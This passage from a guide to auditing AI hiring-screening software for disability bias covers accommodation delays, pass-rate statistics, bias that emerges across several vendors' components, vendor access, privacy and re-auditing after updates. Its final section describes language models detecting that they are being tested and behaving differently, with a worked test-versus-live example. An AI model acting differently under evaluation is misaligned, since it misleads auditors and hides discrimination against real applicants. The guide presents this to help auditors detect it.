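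Testers should measure the wait for an accommodation from when the applicant first mentions the problem. If they start when a staff member opens a case, they won't count a week that the applicant's message sat unread. An average can also hide a long wait. If nine applicants wait one day and the tenth waits 30, the average is 3.9 days, which sounds acceptable, but the tenth has probably lost the job.

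Comparing pass rates reliably requires many applicants. Suppose 18 of 40 applicants who receive an accommodation pass, or 45 percent, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 45 percent rate runs from about 30 to 60 percent, so the difference is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. If 180 of 400 passed, the interval would be about 40 to 50 percent, and the employer should look for a cause.

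A normal pass rate among applicants who ask for accommodations doesn't prove that the screening is fair, because these applicants may be better or worse qualified than others, or the alternative test may be too easy. A reviewer should compare a sample of their work with the work of people who took the standard test.

### When every part passes separately

An applicant's score may depend on several companies' software. Suppose one company's parser reads 98 percent of résumé fields correctly, another company's ranking program gives identical scores to identical fields, and the employer advances everyone who scores at least 70. One applicant should score 73, but the parser misses her latest job because of her résumé's layout, and she scores 68. The system rejects her even though each company can show a good test result for its own part.

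The discrimination appears only when the parts interact, a problem that *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) calls "evaluation convolution". It is also hard to identify which part is responsible. In the example, either correcting the parser or lowering the pass mark to 65 would let the applicant pass, so the employer and the parser company can blame each other. Even when everyone agrees on the cause, the company that can fix it may not have the legal duty to do so.

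They also argue that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. This seems too pessimistic about detecting problems. An employer can submit a test application and see whether the system rejects it, without knowing anything about the code. The argument is more convincing about causes, because an employer can investigate them only if it can see what each part of the system produced. In the example, somebody would have to enter the missing job by hand and rescore the applicant. A result of 73 would show that the parser's omission lowered her score.

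Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording the software version, settings and pass mark behind each decision, along with any manual changes. When a test reveals a fault, the employer can use these records to find the people it affected and reconsider their applications. They also want contracts to specify who must correct which problems, how quickly and at whose expense. Their paper reviews research and regulation and includes a fictional example, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their recommendations in practice. Still, recording versions and settings takes little effort, and without that record an employer may never learn which applicants a faulty update rejected.

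### Access to vendors' systems

Vendors often ask customers to trust their internal tests. Workday said in June 2026 that "we rigorously test our products" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). That may well be true, but an employer can't tell from it whether the tests covered employment gaps or people who use screen readers.

New York's law doesn't make vendors responsible for audits, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. An employer has more influence before it signs a contract. It could insist on advance notice of updates, the output of each stage, and a test account that runs the same models as the live system. It could also ask for permission to share the results with an outside auditor. None of this would require the vendor to reveal its source code.

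Pymetrics gave researchers unusually good access, and its agreement with Bommasani and colleagues didn't allow it to edit or veto their work. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

Auditors with partial access can also get wrong answers. *Access Denied* (2025) examined the effect of giving auditors less data. With smaller samples, the typical estimate stayed close to the original, but individual estimates varied enough to suggest disparities where none existed. Removing features that had little influence on the model made little difference. This may not hold for atypical candidates, because a feature that rarely matters, such as the length of pauses in an interview, could decide the result for someone who stammers.

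### Keeping disability data private

Paired tests and message tests use invented people, so employers can run them without collecting any disability data. This is a good reason to start with them. Monitoring requires some real records, such as who asked for an accommodation and when they received it.

Removing names isn't enough to protect applicants' privacy. If a report says that one deaf applicant applied for a job in March and failed the interview, her recruiter will know who she is. Someone outside the hiring team should therefore do the analysis, combine results from many vacancies and leave out very small groups.

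Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to published figures so that readers can't work out whether a particular person is in the data. The noise might typically change a count by one or two. This hardly matters for a group of 500, but if three of six blind applicants passed, the published figure could easily be two or four. The noise therefore most distorts the results of the groups that most need protection. An employer with so few blind applicants would learn more by asking them what went wrong, as long as answering is voluntary and recruiters never see the replies.

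### When an update makes a result out of date

A test result applies only to the version the auditor tested. Bias can change between model releases, and a new parser, a rewritten instruction or a different pass mark can also change who gets through.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter, and after vendor updates or major changes to job requirements or the applicant pool. Repeating the trials with disabled testers every time would be expensive, but the employer could rerun the paired tests and request messages automatically before each update goes live. It could reserve the full trials for major releases and any change to the screens that applicants use.

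Vendors may not announce every update, so an employer could score the same 50 invented applications every night to detect changes. If the software normally gives repeatable scores and 12 of them change overnight, something in the system has changed, and the employer should ask the vendor what. If the scores usually vary a little, the employer first needs to measure that variation to avoid mistaking it for an update.

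### Models that recognise a test

Advanced language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. No known study has checked whether screening software does this with job applications, but an auditor can easily make a test too obvious. Two nearly identical résumés in one prompt suggest a bias test, and so does an applicant called Jane Doe who worked at Acme Corporation.

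More realistic applications reduce this risk. The auditor can base them on real résumés, with the owners' permission and the identifying details changed, and submit them at ordinary intervals among genuine applications. She can then compare the results with those from the vendor's test site.

Suppose an auditor submits 400 pairs of applications, each containing a disabled and a non-disabled version of the same applicant. On the test site, the software rejects only the disabled version in 4 pairs and only the non-disabled version in 3. In the live system, the same pairs produce 22 and 8 such rejections. The model may be responding to signs of a test, but the two sites might also run different versions or use different pass marks, so the auditor should check those first. Whatever the explanation, the employer has to fix the live system because it rejects real applicants.
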